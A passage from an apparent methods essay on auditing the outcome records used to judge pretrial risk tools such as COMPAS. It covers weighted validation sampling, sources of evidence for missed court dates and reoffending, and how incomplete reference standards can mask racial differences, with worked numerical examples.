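Most files with no recorded failure contain no hidden one either, so much of the effort in a simple random audit goes to reviewing them. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026), which concerns health records, proposes reviewing every recorded case and only a sample of the rest. All the hidden cases are in this larger, sampled group, which makes sensitivity hard to estimate precisely.

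Auditors who oversample recorded failures have to weight the results to estimate sensitivity. Suppose they check 200 of the 860 Black defendants with a recorded failure and 200 of the 3,140 without one, and find 167 true failures in the first sample and 31 in the second. Of these 198 true failures, 167 were recorded, which gives an unweighted sensitivity of 84%. Each file in the first sample represents 4.3 files and each in the second represents 15.7, so the weighted sensitivity is about 60%.

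*Orthogonal Validation-Augmented Cox Regression with Internally Validated Failure Indicators* (2026) allows the chance of an audit to depend on anything already in the data, such as race or the recorded outcome, as long as it does not depend on the true outcome among people who are alike on those facts. Interviews could easily break this condition, because people who reoffended may be harder to find or less willing to talk. *Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample* (2025) points out that a standard correction assumes a simple random sample, which many audits don't have.

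Reviewers can also disagree. *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling* (2025) describes a planned audit of 100 patients' charts that began with a pilot of four. Two auditors reviewed each of the four charts, which let the team measure agreement and showed that the form had no code for values the auditors couldn't find. A court audit would need a similar pilot, preferably with reviewers who can't see the defendant's race.

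ProPublica ran its own audit of 400 random cases and found 15 (3.75%) in which a score was matched to the wrong criminal record. That is too few errors to show whether the error rate differed by race.

### Better evidence for missed court dates

An audit of missed court dates can use evidence of why people were absent. If the court file marks the Norfolk man absent, jail records may show that another county was holding him that day, or returned mail may show that he never got the notice. Mapping Pretrial Injustice reports that many people in Harris County, Texas, missed a hearing because someone told them the wrong date or because the jail was still processing them less than 12 hours beforehand.

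Later entries in the file show whether a person who missed a court date came back. In New Orleans, 58.5% of low-risk defendants who missed a date returned on their own, according to the Vera Institute of Justice's *Most pretrial defendants released to the community return to court*. Researchers can also ask people directly, as in the Safety and Justice Challenge's *Getting to Court as Scheduled* (2023) in Lake County, Illinois, although the answers may be self-serving.

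If the outcome is flight, auditors can skip files with no FTA, because a defendant who attended every hearing did not flee. The flight rate is the FTA rate multiplied by the share of absences that were flight. Suppose 20% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants have an FTA, and auditors check 300 absences in each group, classifying 30 as flight among Black defendants and 50 among white defendants. The flight rate is then 2% in both groups, and the interval for the gap is less than ±1 percentage point. The same auditing effort would give a far less precise estimate for new offences. The classification is the weak point, because files seldom record a motive. Auditors would have to agree on a rule, such as counting an absence as flight if it lasted several months with no sign of illness or custody.

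### Better evidence for new offences

Auditors have no comparable source for offending. Police incident reports name some suspects who were never arrested, so a local department could search them for released defendants. But many reports name no suspect, and none cover unreported crimes. For this reason, Fogliato and colleagues (2021) describe arrest rates calculated from police data as probable upper limits on the true rates. Convictions would leave out even more offences. Kennedy and colleagues cite New York data in which only about half of new felony filings and 37% of new misdemeanour filings led to a conviction. Confidential interviews can reveal offences that police never heard about, but only if people admit them.

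*Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das 2026) shows that a model can do almost perfectly in an audit and still miss most events. Rafe and Das used an AI model to find pregnant people in 5 million police reports of Texas car crashes. In a sample that human reviewers checked without seeing the model's answers, the model's sensitivity was 0.999 and its specificity was 1.000. But the reports mentioned only about 3% of the pregnant drivers expected from birth statistics, and officers were far more likely to mention a pregnancy when the driver was hurt. The audit measured only how well the model read the reports, so it could not detect pregnancies that officers left out.

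An incomplete reference standard can also hide a racial difference in sensitivity. Suppose that 40% of both Black and white defendants reoffend, and that arrests capture 60% of the Black reoffenders and 45% of the white ones. Auditors combine police reports with interviews and find 80% of the Black reoffenders and 60% of the white ones, including everyone who was arrested. They would calculate a sensitivity of 0.75 for both groups (0.60 / 0.80 and 0.45 / 0.60) and conclude that the arrest records were equally accurate. Dividing the recorded rates by 0.75 would widen the gap from six points (24% and 18%) to eight (32% and 24%), although the true gap is zero.

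It is safer to treat the result of such an audit as a lower limit on α. Suppose auditors in Florida had found that at least 5% of white defendants, or 123 people, were hidden reoffenders, and that COMPAS had flagged 41 of them. If the true α were 0.12, only the other 171 hidden reoffenders would have unknown scores. The range for the white false positive rate would narrow from 4.6%–29.2% to 11.5%–25.8%, still far below the recorded Black rate of 44.8%.
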